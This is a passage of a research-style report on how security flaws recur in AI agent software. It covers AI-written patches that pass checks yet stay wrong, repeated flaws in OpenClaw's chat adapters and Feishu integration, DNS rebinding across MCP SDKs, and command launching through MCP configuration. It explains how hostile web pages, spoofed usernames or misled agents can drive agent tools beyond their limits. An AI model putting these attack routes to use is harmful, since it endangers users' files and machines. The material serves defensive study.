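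Their main example is a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on some mixtures of numbers and text. The developers corrected the faulty condition so that the function treated these mixtures as numbers, while an AI patch made it return an error. Both patches stopped the crash and passed the old tests, but the AI patch failed the developers' new test, which expected a list of ten numbers. It had closed the security flaw but broken a legitimate use of the function, so the 40% figure is not the share of patches that leave software open to attack.

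For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, based at Georgia Tech, ran 10 combinations of coding agent and model on 63 crashes from a US government competition and read all 630 resulting patches. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, compared with 33 for a 2025 system on the same task. Even with the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed the automated checks were wrong.

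Across all the combinations, 145 patches passed the checks but were wrong, some for more than one reason. The most common problem was that the patch changed the program's normal behaviour (55 cases). In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom and left the root cause, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak or incomplete. These last two groups resemble the incomplete fixes that human developers write. The competition's organisers had planted the flaws, which may make them easier or harder to repair than natural ones.

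Xu and colleagues report that the coding agent Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 flaws, a higher success rate. But they counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so some of the 16 could be wrong by Team Atlanta's standard.

More demanding automated checks help, and Meta (2025) added two to its AutoPatchBench benchmark. One uses fuzzing to look for other inputs that still cause trouble, and the other compares the patched program's behaviour with that of a known good fix. But a team repairing a new flaw can't use the second check, because it has no known good fix to compare with.

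Wang and colleagues found that fuzzing couldn't separate better patches from worse ones either. They built a patching agent, Kumushi, which first generates many inputs that cause the same crash and records which functions each one runs. A model then works on the 20 functions with the strongest links to the crash. On 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, Kumushi and OpenAI's Codex did about equally well on the original demonstration of the flaw, the projects' tests and new crashing inputs found by fuzzing. Experts compared the patches for 144 flaws without knowing which system had written them. They preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 equal. Kumushi's patches more often repaired the root cause.

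Most of this research concerns memory errors and crashes, which are easy to detect automatically. Path traversal and prompt injection often cause neither, so automated checks of agent tools may miss even more bad patches.

### 1Password's test of 6,080 patches

The largest recent test covered six newly disclosed flaws whose fixes required changes in several places. One was in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each produced 540 patches per flaw. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. 1Password sells password and access management software and displays the results alongside product demonstrations on its research page, so it has a commercial interest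 in the attention the results attract.

The researchers sorted the remaining 6,080 patches into five groups. 1Password reports a combined 53.9% for the last three, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives a separate figure for each.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
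| Left the flaw open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of patches to fall into the first group. They also varied the information in the requests, deliberately misstating the cause or the fix in some of them. With correct information, 31% of patches fully fixed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged, compared with 15% with incorrect information. A mistaken root cause can therefore undermine the repair as well as the search for variants.

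Many of the successful patches were also fragile. More than a third of those in the first two groups blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One flaw let outsiders run code through a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often patched it by altering suspicious characters in the input, but other inputs might still get through. The better fix was to replace the component with a restricted version.

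The study's percentages are uncertain. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the full paper, points out that the two models also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' grades only 65.9% of the time. For one Linux flaw, the official fix that the graders used as a reference contained an error, which the maintainers soon corrected. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught 24 of these. If the other 224 also count as new flaws, the share of all patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%.

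Other problems could make the models look worse than they are. 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not include the newest models, and stronger ones have appeared since. The study also didn't compare the models with human developers working on the same flaws. That matters because *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* found defects in several official patches, one of which didn't stop the original demonstration.

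In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the researchers write that the models often addressed only some of the vulnerable routes through the code. The models tended to repair the route in the demonstration and miss a parallel one that led to the same flaw. This is the finding most relevant to sibling tools, and it does not depend on the exact percentages. Even flyingpenguin accepts it, because it comes from reading the patches and not from the automated grades.

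## How often flaws recur in AI agents and MCP servers

Few researchers have measured how often a class of flaw returns in AI software after a fix. The most direct figures come from x.js, Afonso and colleagues' collection of Node.js flaws, which covers ordinary JavaScript packages as well as AI agents. Studies of MCP servers count flaws rather than recurrences, but they show how often separate developers make the same mistake and how maintainers respond.

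### How x.js confirms a flaw

x.js covers four classes of flaw. Two are path traversal and command injection. The others are code injection, in which a program runs outside text as code, and prototype pollution, in which outside input changes a template that other JavaScript objects inherit from.

Afonso and colleagues started from GitHub's advisories for npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and excluded any that GitHub had withdrawn or not reviewed. Withdrawn advisories could inflate a count of repeats because some are duplicates, such as GitLab's *GHSA-qp56-gp47-jwj3* (2026), which duplicates an earlier notice about the AI agent OpenClaw.

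Each flaw needed a working exploit. Where nobody had published one, an AI agent wrote it from the advisory. An AI-written exploit can appear to work without using the flaw, for instance by reading a secret file itself instead of making the package read it. The researchers split every exploit into preparation, attack, check and clean-up, and monitored each part with a program. The attack had to go through functions that the package offers to other programs, carry outside input to a dangerous operation of the right type, and use no other means of producing the result. The check had to fail before the attack and succeed after it. The researchers inspected 100 of the 1,159 advisories whose exploits passed all these tests, and found all 100 exploits valid.

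The analysis of recurrence uses a larger set of 1,397 advisories. For some of these, the program could not trace the input to the dangerous operation. The researchers read 30 such cases and attributed the failures to the tracing or to a wrong label, not to the exploit.

An advisory counts as a recurrence if an earlier advisory covered the same class of flaw in the same package, the patch for the earlier flaw blocks that flaw's exploit, and the new flaw affects a version released after that patch. This definition can capture flaws in sibling tools only when the tools belong to the same package, as OpenClaw's do.

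### The rise in 2026

Through 2024, recurrences made up 1% to 10% of each year's advisories. The share rose to 14% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, with data up to July. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps, had more advisories than any other package.

| Advisories in 2026 | Total | Recurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 56 | 50 | 89% |
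| All other packages | 222 | 75 | 34% |
| All packages | 278 | 125 | 45% |

OpenClaw accounts for 40% of the year's recurrences, but removing it still leaves a share more than twice that of 2025.

OpenClaw's 89% is less striking given how many advisories it has. With 56 advisories and only four classes, at least 52 must repeat the class of an earlier one. To count as a recurrence, an advisory also had to affect a version released after an earlier fix, and 50 did. Any package with many advisories will tend to have a high share of recurrences for the same reason. Advisories have also become more concentrated, with the five packages that had the most receiving 7% of the total in 2021 and 32% in 2026.

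Counting packages instead of advisories reduces this effect. Excluding OpenClaw, 21% of packages with an advisory in 2026 had at least one recurrence, compared with at most 10% in earlier years. Recurrence became more common across packages, but the increase was smaller than the jump from 14% to 45%.

### Days for agents, years for libraries

For recurrences published since 2025, Afonso and colleagues also measured the time since the previous advisory for the same package and class of flaw. In AI agents and tools, the median was 11 days across 61 recurrences, and 80% came within a month. In other libraries, the median was 2.8 years across 42 recurrences in 16 packages. These two groups account for 103 of the roughly 130 gaps measured, and the paper gives no median for the rest.

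The 11-day figure mostly describes OpenClaw. It excludes nine recurrences whose previous advisory came out on the same day or later. Even if all nine were in OpenClaw, OpenClaw would still account for 41 of the 61 gaps for AI software. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, so its gaps could be no longer than a few months, whereas a library from 2015 can have a gap of many years. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that developers of agents repeat mistakes faster than other developers.

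Of the 25 gaps longer than a year in older libraries, 20 ended between February and May 2026, after earlier advisories from 2019 to 2023. Something seems to have prompted people to find the later flaws around the same time.

### Where OpenClaw's flaws repeat

The 56 advisories in x.js are a small part of OpenClaw's total. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Many concern permissions, which x.js does not cover. The number affecting OpenClaw's connections to chat platforms rose from 35 in February to 119 by mid-April.

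OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each of 15 chat platforms, including Telegram, Slack and Discord. Its owner can list who may give it instructions, and each adapter checks the sender against that list. In 13 advisories, an adapter relied on a name that the sender could change. The Nextcloud Talk adapter, for example, accepted either a permanent account ID or a display name, so any user could take the display name "alice" and pass as the Alice on the list. Telegram's adapter accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can claim.

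The fix for both platforms was to stop accepting names. The developers also had to reverse an existing test for Telegram's adapter, which treated matching by username as correct behaviour.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated error to developers building each adapter around its own platform's conventions, with no shared code to determine which kind of identity to trust. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. These flaws are the clearest public evidence of a mistake recurring across sibling tools that have the same owner and purpose but separate code.

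The 13 advisories are weaker evidence that the developers fixed one adapter and forgot the others. They seem to come from the February set, which began with a coordinated audit that produced 73 advisories. The auditors may have found the error in several adapters at once, which is the purpose of searching for variants.

### Four path traversals in one integration

Several of OpenClaw's path traversal advisories concern its integration with Feishu, a workplace chat app. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26321* (2026) describes one function that treated a media address supplied by an outsider as a path on the user's computer and read the file there. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.14 by sending such requests through code that restricts reads to permitted folders, according to OSV's *GHSA-8jpq-5h99-ff5r* (2026).

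A second advisory followed on 3 March. OSV's *GHSA-vj3g-5px3-gr46* (2026) describes a download function that used outside text to name temporary files, which let an outsider make OpenClaw write files elsewhere on the machine. This time the developers looked beyond the one function and added a test that checks the project's code for the same unsafe file naming, according to GCVE's *GHSA-vj3g-5px3-gr46* (2026).

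A third flaw let outsiders read files through image uploads and did not involve temporary files. NixOS's *CVE-2026-41363* lists versions 2026.2.6 to 2026.3.24 as affected, so the flaw was already in the code when the developers fixed the first one in version 2026.2.14. Searching the Feishu integration for other functions that read files from outside input might have found it six weeks earlier.

The developers released a fix for the third flaw in version 2026.3.28, but OpenClaw's *GHSA-5fc7-f62m-8983* calls that fix incomplete. Document uploads could still read files outside the permitted folder until version 2026.4.8. The third and fourth advisories could both count as recurrences in x.js, although the third describes an overlooked flaw and the fourth an incomplete fix.

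Path traversal has also appeared outside the chat integrations, in OpenClaw's code for parsing media (OSV, *GHSA-f6pf-4gjx-c94r*, 2026). Afonso and colleagues do not say which parts of OpenClaw their 50 recurrences affect, so the share in sibling integrations is unknown.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenClaw's later flaws resemble its earlier ones. The researchers wrote search rules from 229 advisories and tried them on 217 that they collected afterwards. The rules flagged 67% of the later flaws in one search program and 75% in CodeQL, while standard security rules flagged 22% and 14%, respectively. A developer could therefore have learned from the earlier flaws what to look for in many of the later ones. But the new rules raised many false alarms on OpenClaw's current code, so a match doesn't establish that two flaws have the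 same root cause.

### Why the cause of the increase is uncertain

Audits may explain part of the increase, because someone who examines a whole package can find several old flaws that earlier fixes left in place. The libraries handlebars and vm2 each received five advisories within four days, as you would expect from an audit. Afonso and colleagues also point to a campaign that reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. More audits would explain why so many long gaps ended in the same few months.

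Popular packages also attract more scrutiny. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. It could have far more advisories than a little-known package even if its code were no worse.

AI-written code is another possible cause. Vibe Security Radar, a website that looks for the origins of flaws, traces the second Feishu flaw to a change of 5 February 2026 that lists an AI model as co-author. A person later rewrote the code and kept the mistake. This is only one case, and the site relies on an AI model to confirm its findings. Afonso and colleagues found declared AI help in the patches for 12 of the 245 advisories from 2026 whose patches they could measure. Developers don't always declare such help, and a count of patches doesn't show who wrote the original flaws.

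Poor fixes cause some recurrences, as the fourth Feishu advisory shows. But x.js's definition requires the earlier patch to stop the earlier exploit, so it excludes the most obvious failures. Afonso and colleagues found 94 advisories whose exploit still worked on the version listed as fixed. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, but in two packages the exploit also worked on the latest release, which every advisory listed as safe. One package had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

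Researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code to separate these explanations. A flaw older than the previous fix, like the third one in Feishu, is one the developers overlooked, while a newer flaw is either a new mistake or a regression. The recurrence figures rely on advisory publication dates, which can be years after the mistake. They also can't separate an increase in flaws from an increase in searching, because nobody knows how many people were looking for flaws in each package.

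Two path traversals in one package may have unrelated causes, so a shared class label doesn't show that a flaw recurred. A patch only has to stop one exploit, so some of the "fixed" flaws in x.js may never have been removed.

### Published flaws in MCP servers

He et al. found 119 CVE records that mentioned MCP up to February 2026. The same abbreviation is used in chip packaging, industrial control and Linux drivers, and only 24 records remained after filtering. In 18 of the 24 (75%), the software passed outside input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. Four involved weak access control and three involved gaps in the protocol, with some records in more than one category.

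These 24 records provide little evidence about recurrence over time, because many list only a year. The researchers assigned those to 1 January, so 14 of the 24 appear to date from January 2025. Some products have more than one recorded flaw, including the MCP project's own Git server, which has three.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, gathered 53 flaws from 45 servers, 35 from the National Vulnerability Database and 18 from problem reports on the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers. A search of the database alone would have missed those 18, about a third. Both studies used the same search term at about the same time, so they probably share many records and do not independently confirm each other.

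The 53 flaws were spread across 45 servers, so at most eight servers had more than one. In 43 of the flaws (81%), outside input reached a sensitive operation such as a command, a file path or a database query. The collection therefore shows different developers making similar mistakes, but it provides little evidence on whether any of them repeated their own.

Li and Gao found a similar pattern in a much broader search. Their automated analysis of servers from four of their six registries identified 833 with exploitable flaws. The analysis included servers that may have few users, whereas Shi and colleagues' extra reports came from popular ones.

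### How maintainers respond

Shi and colleagues also followed what happened after each report. Maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, taking an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 were still unfixed when the study ended, an average of 92.3 days after they were reported. Maintainers had replied about nine of those 12 but not about the other three.

The average repair changed 204 lines of code in three or four files. Maintainers replaced the unsafe code with a safer design in 19 cases, filtered or checked the input in 17, removed the feature in three, and isolated the program in two. Four of the 41 repaired flaws, about 10%, were still exploitable. This is close to the rates of incomplete fixes in ordinary software, but with so few cases the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

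One weak repair was in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages and documents into text. It had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, which let an outsider make it fetch pages from a private network. The maintainers added a check from an outside project to block private addresses, which made the two projects siblings. A user then pointed out that the check had the same weaknesses as the original.

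As a stopgap for unrepaired servers, Shi and colleagues suggest adding warnings to each tool's description and asking the model to reconsider every call. In tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share of 792 attack prompts that succeeded at least once fell from 64% to 0.13%, or one prompt. But the server's code remains vulnerable, and the warnings don't stop anyone who can call the server without going through a model.

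In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the public internet four times in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers, tested 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities. Of the 414 servers tested, 380 (92%) did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, although some of these used other credentials.

Padilla's results also show why flaws in hosted servers are hard to follow up. Of the 464 servers he confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) were gone three days later. A vulnerable server may disappear because its owner repaired it, abandoned it or moved the same code to a new address. Some maintainers fixed flaws within 24 hours, while others did not reply for weeks or had abandoned the code. Padilla has not yet published full figures on responses, and he checked the findings alone. He also could not test servers that run only on users' own computers, which may be the majority.

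### One bug behind several tools

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) reports another hands-on test, which found 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. The test program checks each tool's behavior against its own description, so it can find flaws that do not cause a crash. For example, if a tool is described as opening files in a project folder, the program tries many altered paths and watches for files opened elsewhere. An AI model selects relevant checks from a set of 74 and suggests starting inputs, but it does not decide whether a flaw exists. The program reported 508 candidates, and the researchers rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253.

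The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 that the researchers could test properly, not of all MCP servers. The researchers started with a directory of 13,875 records, but many servers failed to start or needed an account with an outside service. About 10% of the 3,405 tools on the 273 servers had a confirmed bug. The true share is probably higher, because the program could run only about 1,500 tools in each of three repeat trials.

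The results also depend on the method. CodeQL flagged 95 of the same 273 servers, but only 56 of those were among the 118 that ToFu flagged. Three repeat trials of ToFu each produced about 430 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three.

The types of flaw differ greatly between these tests and the public reports.

| Type of flaw | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Ananto and colleagues |
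|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 27 | 3 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 9 | 64 |
| Running outside code | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| SSRF | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Reflected output | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| Log injection | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Other | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 53 | 253 |

In reflected output, a tool returns outside text without making it safe to display on a web page. In log injection, outside text creates false entries in a program's logs. Together they make up 68% of ToFu's bugs. Both are usually less serious than command injection, so researchers and maintainers may be less likely to publish advisories for them. Ananto and colleagues also did not count a tool as flawed for running commands if that was its purpose. Path traversal makes up 17% to 25% of the flaws in each of the three collections.

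In ToFu's results, ten reports of path traversal in one media-processing server all came from a single bug, so one repair could fix them all. In a server for finding research papers, 20 reports came from 19 separate bugs of four types. At least 15 of those bugs repeated a type already present in the server, and each needed its own fix.

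## Case: the MCP project's own servers and software kits

The MCP project publishes example servers, a testing program called the Inspector, and software development kits (SDKs) in several programming languages. They all follow the same protocol, and outside developers copy them or build on them. Since mid-2025, two kinds of flaw have repeatedly turned up in them. Two servers failed to keep an agent inside a permitted folder or code repository, and several SDKs left servers open to DNS rebinding, an attack that lets a web page reach a program on the visitor's own machine. Outside researchers also object to how MCP applications launch programs, but the project does not accept that this is a flaw in the SDKs.

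The table lists the public notices in date order, including two for related products from outside the project.

| Public notice | Product | Type of flaw | CVE number | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Inspector | Missing authentication | CVE-2025-49596 | 0.14.1 |
| 1 July 2025 | Filesystem server | Folder limit (similar names) | CVE-2025-53110 | 2025.7.1 |
| 1 July 2025 | Filesystem server | Folder limit (links) | CVE-2025-53109 | 2025.7.1 |
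| 2 December 2025 | TypeScript SDK | DNS rebinding | CVE-2025-66414 | 1.24.0 |
| 2 December 2025 | Python SDK | DNS rebinding | CVE-2025-66416 | 1.23.0 |
| 17 December 2025 | Git server | Repository limit | CVE-2025-68145 | 2025.12.17 or 2025.12.18 |
| 7 January 2026 | Microsoft's Playwright server | DNS rebinding | CVE-2025-9611 | 0.0.40 |
| 1 April 2026 | Go SDK | DNS rebinding | CVE-2026-34742 | 1.4.0 |
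| 7 April 2026 | Java SDK | DNS rebinding | CVE-2026-35568 | 1.0.0 |
| 2026 | Rust SDK | DNS rebinding | CVE-2026-42559 | 1.4.0 |
| 27 August 2026 | mcp-go, an independent library | DNS rebinding | CVE-2026-81092 | 0.56.0 |

Developers may have released some fixes before the notices appeared, so the gaps between rows don't show how long users went without a fix.

### Folder limits in two servers

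Like the invented company's file reader, the filesystem server gives an agent access to files in folders the user has chosen. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two ways to bypass its folder check.

The first flaw was in how the server compared paths. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could allow access to other files if the start of their path matched a permitted folder. Under a check like that, permission to open a folder called "project" also covers a neighbouring folder called "project-payroll". The second flaw, listed in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), involved symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. A link inside the permitted folder could lead the server to a file outside it. The developers fixed the flaws in separate code changes and released both fixes in the same version. Fixing only the path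 comparison would not have stopped links from leading out of the folder.

The git server resembles the invented code-repository tool. A user can limit it to one repository at startup, but the server did not check that the location in each later request was inside that repository, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A misled agent could therefore work on any other repository the server could open. The notice appeared five and a half months after the two for the filesystem server.

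The two servers almost certainly shared no checking code. The filesystem server is a package on npm, the JavaScript package registry, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists the git server on PyPI, the Python equivalent. The developers would have had to rewrite the July fix to use it in the git server.

The mistakes also differed. The filesystem server had a check that was too easy to satisfy, and the git server had no check on one of its inputs. He et al. attribute the git flaw to an incomplete check, but the official description is that the check was missing. A search for faulty path comparisons would have found nothing in the git server because it made no comparison. It would have worked better to test each server by setting a limit, requesting something outside it and seeing whether the server refused. The git notice lists no starting version, which suggests that the flaw was already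 there in July, when such a test could have caught it.

The December fix follows any links in the permitted repository's path and the requested path to find where each leads before comparing them. This avoids the filesystem server's mistake with links. It isn't public whether the git server's developers learned this from the earlier case or already knew it.

He and colleagues count two more flaws in the git server, CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68144. The second was a command injection in several of the server's tools, which passed their inputs to the Git program without cleaning them. The developers fixed it in the December release. He and colleagues advise anyone who wraps an existing program to call it through a library, or at least without a command shell.

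Users checking whether they were safe found conflicting notices. Under the filesystem server's older numbering scheme, GitLab lists 0.6.3 as the first safe version, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.4. INCIBE's notice for the git server advises upgrading to version 2025.12.17 "upon release", which implies that the notice came out before the fix, but Docker's *CVE-2025-68145* gives 2025.12.18. INCIBE rates the git server flaw as medium in severity, while He and colleagues rate it as critical.

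Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the servers as educational examples that are not ready for production use, and states that the repository is not eligible for vulnerability reports. This seems to conflict with the notices above, though the maintainers may have adopted the policy afterwards. A small team can reasonably decline to promise full support for sample code, but if the project declines reports about an example, developers who have copied its mistakes are less likely to learn of them.

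### How a web page can reach a local server

Developers often leave out passwords when a server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But the web browser also runs on that computer, and it executes code from the pages the user visits. Browsers limit what that code can do with the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from freely using another site, and they tell sites apart mainly by name.

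DNS translates internet names into numerical addresses. In DNS rebinding, the owner of a hostile site changes its DNS entry after the page has loaded, so that the site's name leads to the visitor's machine. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page send requests to that machine and read the replies. If an MCP server is listening at that address, the page can use its tools as an agent would.

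A local server can block a rebinding attack with a simple check. A web request normally includes a Host header, which gives the name the sender was trying to reach, and often an Origin header, which gives the site whose page sent it. In a rebinding attack, these headers still contain the hostile site's name, so the server can reject any request with a name it doesn't expect. Requiring a password or access token also works.

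Many local MCP servers avoid this risk because they communicate with the application through stdio, the standard input and output channels between programs on one machine, and have no network address for a web page to reach. According to Docker's *CVE-2025-66414*, the TypeScript SDK's flaw affected servers that ran on the user's machine without authentication, had not turned on the SDK's protection, and used HTTP, the web's protocol. The notice adds that MCP's security guidance already advised against running local HTTP servers without authentication.

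### The same gap in one SDK after another

The first flaw was in the Inspector, a tool developers use to try out MCP servers. Its proxy launches those servers on the developer's machine. The proxy did not check who sent requests, so an outsider could make it run commands, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025). Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable reported the flaw.

GitLab lists the Inspector flaw as missing authentication, not as DNS rebinding. That description fits only the Inspector. A broader description, that a local program trusted every request that reached it, also fits servers built with the project's SDKs. The notices for the first two SDKs appeared almost six months later. Nothing public shows whether the project searched in June for other programs with the same problem.

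By the end of August 2025, someone had found a DNS rebinding flaw in Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Arawa's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) shows that the flaw's CVE number was reserved on 28 August. The public notice did not appear until January. GCVE (2026) credits Jonathan Leitschuh with the discovery and attributes the flaw to a missing Origin header check. The August date doesn't show that the MCP project knew about the flaw then.

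The TypeScript and Python SDKs already contained protection against DNS rebinding, but it was off by default. The project seems to have handled the two flaws together. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) list the same reservation time, to the millisecond. The two notices also have nearly identical titles and the same label, CWE-1188, for an insecure default setting.

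That announcement did not cover the other official SDKs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), published 120 days later, describes the same insecure default in the Go SDK. A notice for the Java SDK followed within a week. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-35568*, the Java SDK did not check the Origin header, which violated the MCP specification. RustSec's *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport* reports that the Rust SDK did not check the Host header. In August, almost nine months after the first two SDK notices, OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) reported the same omission in mcp-go.

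The Java notice came from a researcher with the username JLLeitschuh, who had apparently also found the Playwright flaw. If so, an outsider brought the knowledge from one sibling to the other.

The project now has a procedure meant to prevent this. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security page, when someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the other official SDKs have it too. They then coordinate with the other teams so that fixes and notices can come out together, without "leaving some SDKs exposed after others have published". It is unclear whether this procedure existed in December 2025. If it did, the Go, Java and Rust notices suggest that the search was incomplete or that the teams didn't publish together. Those teams may also have fixed their code before publishing the notices, in which case users who kept up to date were protected earlier than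 the notice dates imply.

The usual labels would not have helped anyone find the remaining SDKs either. The TypeScript and Python flaws are filed under the CWE number for insecure defaults, the Java flaw under the one for failing to validate where a request comes from, and the Playwright flaw under the one for exposing a dangerous function. Each label is defensible, but a search for any one of them would miss some of the other flaws. The severity scores are also inconsistent. On the same version of the standard ten-point scale, the Rust flaw scores 8.8 and the Java flaw 5.7, so a company that repairs only high-scoring flaws might update the Rust SDK and leave the Java one.

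He and colleagues partly blame the protocol, writing that the first MCP specification left several requirements for communication between programs undefined and that these omissions spread into SDKs and the applications built on them. Wiz's account of the Java flaw suggests that the specification did require a check of the Origin header. Both could be right if a later version added the requirement, but in either case not every SDK implemented it.

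A shared set of tests might help a fix reach every SDK. Of the 26 SDK problems that *Compatibility at a Cost* reported, maintainers treated five as high priority. They agreed that reporting the study's many other candidates one at a time would be impractical, and invited the researchers to add their tools to the project's planned conformance tests, which check whether an SDK follows the specification. A test that sends each SDK a request with a hostile site's name would work in every language and wouldn't depend on anyone remembering the TypeScript case.

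### What a default setting does

Suppose the invented company runs its three tools as local HTTP servers, and each team uses a different SDK: TypeScript for the file reader, Python for the code-repository tool and Go for the document importer. With protection off by default, each team has to learn about DNS rebinding, find the setting and turn it on. A team that doesn't do this gets no warning, because its server works normally.

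After the project changes the default, a team gets the protection by updating its SDK and loses it only by switching it off. This most helps teams that have never heard of DNS rebinding, since they are the least likely to have changed the setting themselves. But every SDK fix opens a patch gap, and the new default does not protect a server that still runs on last year's SDK. The importer's team would also have had no notice for its own SDK until April 2026, four months after the other two teams got theirs.

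A default can also fail to cover some cases. The Go SDK now protects HTTP servers on the user's own machine by default, according to Vulners' *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Go SDK* (2026). But the Java flaw also exposed servers elsewhere on a private network, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35568 Detail*. If the importer ran on a shared office machine, its team would need to check whether the default applied there.

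### Who should secure the launching of commands

An MCP application often starts its local servers itself. Li and Gao explain that a configuration file gives a command for each local server, and the application runs that command and connects to the new program through stdio. Cantina, a security company, traced this through the Python SDK and found that the SDK passes the configured command straight to the code that starts a new program. The TypeScript SDK works the same way.

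OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". The SDK runs any command it receives, and returns an error only afterwards if the command didn't start an MCP server. This is harmless when the computer's owner wrote the configuration, but dangerous when an online service lets visitors fill it in, because they can then run commands on the service's machines.

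According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers were reviewing possible attacks on AI software when they first found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that allows custom stdio servers. They went on to make more than 30 disclosures to different projects and ran commands on six live commercial services. OX lists ten affected products. At the time of publication, three had patches, one was marked "warning", and the other six were marked only "reported". Two of the products, Bisheng and Jaaz, have the same CVE number in the list, which may be a mistake.

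Developers of some of the products had made similar errors independently. The website of Letta, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote connections, but the service behind it also accepted requests to launch a local program. OX Security's entry for DocsGPT describes a similar flaw, in which one connection type could be swapped for another. Other products got the behaviour from shared code. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that LangChain's MCP adapter and the FastMCP framework pass commands to the official SDK's launching code without adding a check.

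Following up with each project was slow. OX reported a flaw in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, on 11 January 2026, but LangFlow's maintainers didn't directly acknowledge the report until 18 March, despite the researchers' repeated attempts to reach them. More than 900 copies of LangFlow were open to the public internet. OX uses such cases to argue for one repair at the source, which it says it recommended to Anthropic several times.

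According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for checking the input. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that LangChain and Microsoft also told OX the behaviour was expected.

The MCP project explains its reasoning on its security page. An application that launches a server has chosen to run that server's code, so a malicious server can already do anything the user's account allows. The maintainers warn that the launching code is "not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the program it starts, and it does not try to protect the application and the server from each other. Anyone who needs that protection has to provide it separately. The project still accepts reports if an outsider can reach the affected SDK code through a remote connection, or if the flaw lets a program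 escape a sandbox.

The maintainers have the better case on the narrow question of where the flaw lies. Every major programming language has a function that runs a command, and programmers don't usually call that function vulnerable because an application might pass it untrusted input. The mistake is in the application that passes the input. The CVEs in OX's list fit this view, since they are for products that use MCP and none is for an official SDK.

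The Inspector also had a flaw that let outsiders launch commands through stdio, and in that case the project issued a notice and a fix. This is consistent with the maintainers' position, because the Inspector is an application and failed to control who could use the launching feature. But it also means that the project's own developers made the mistake that the project now expects thousands of other developers to avoid. If so many competent people misuse a feature, it may need a safer design even if it works as intended.

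OX has proposed that developers write a fixed list of commands for users to choose from. It has also proposed that the SDK run arbitrary commands only after developers set an option whose name signals danger. OX also suggests that the SDKs themselves could permit only certain commands.

OX's own tests give reason to doubt the last idea. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from the input. The researchers bypassed these protections in one step, because one of the permitted programs could run other commands. OX presents this as evidence that projects can't solve the problem separately. But a list of permitted programs in the SDK would have the same weakness if it included that program, and so would every product that relied on the list.

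A fixed list of complete commands would be much harder to bypass, but it would stop users from adding servers the developer had not anticipated, and connecting new servers freely is a large part of MCP's appeal. The warning option would restrict users less. Many applications would have to turn it on to keep working and would remain exposed, but their developers would at least have seen the warning. OX's complaint that the SDK currently gives developers no such warning seems fair.

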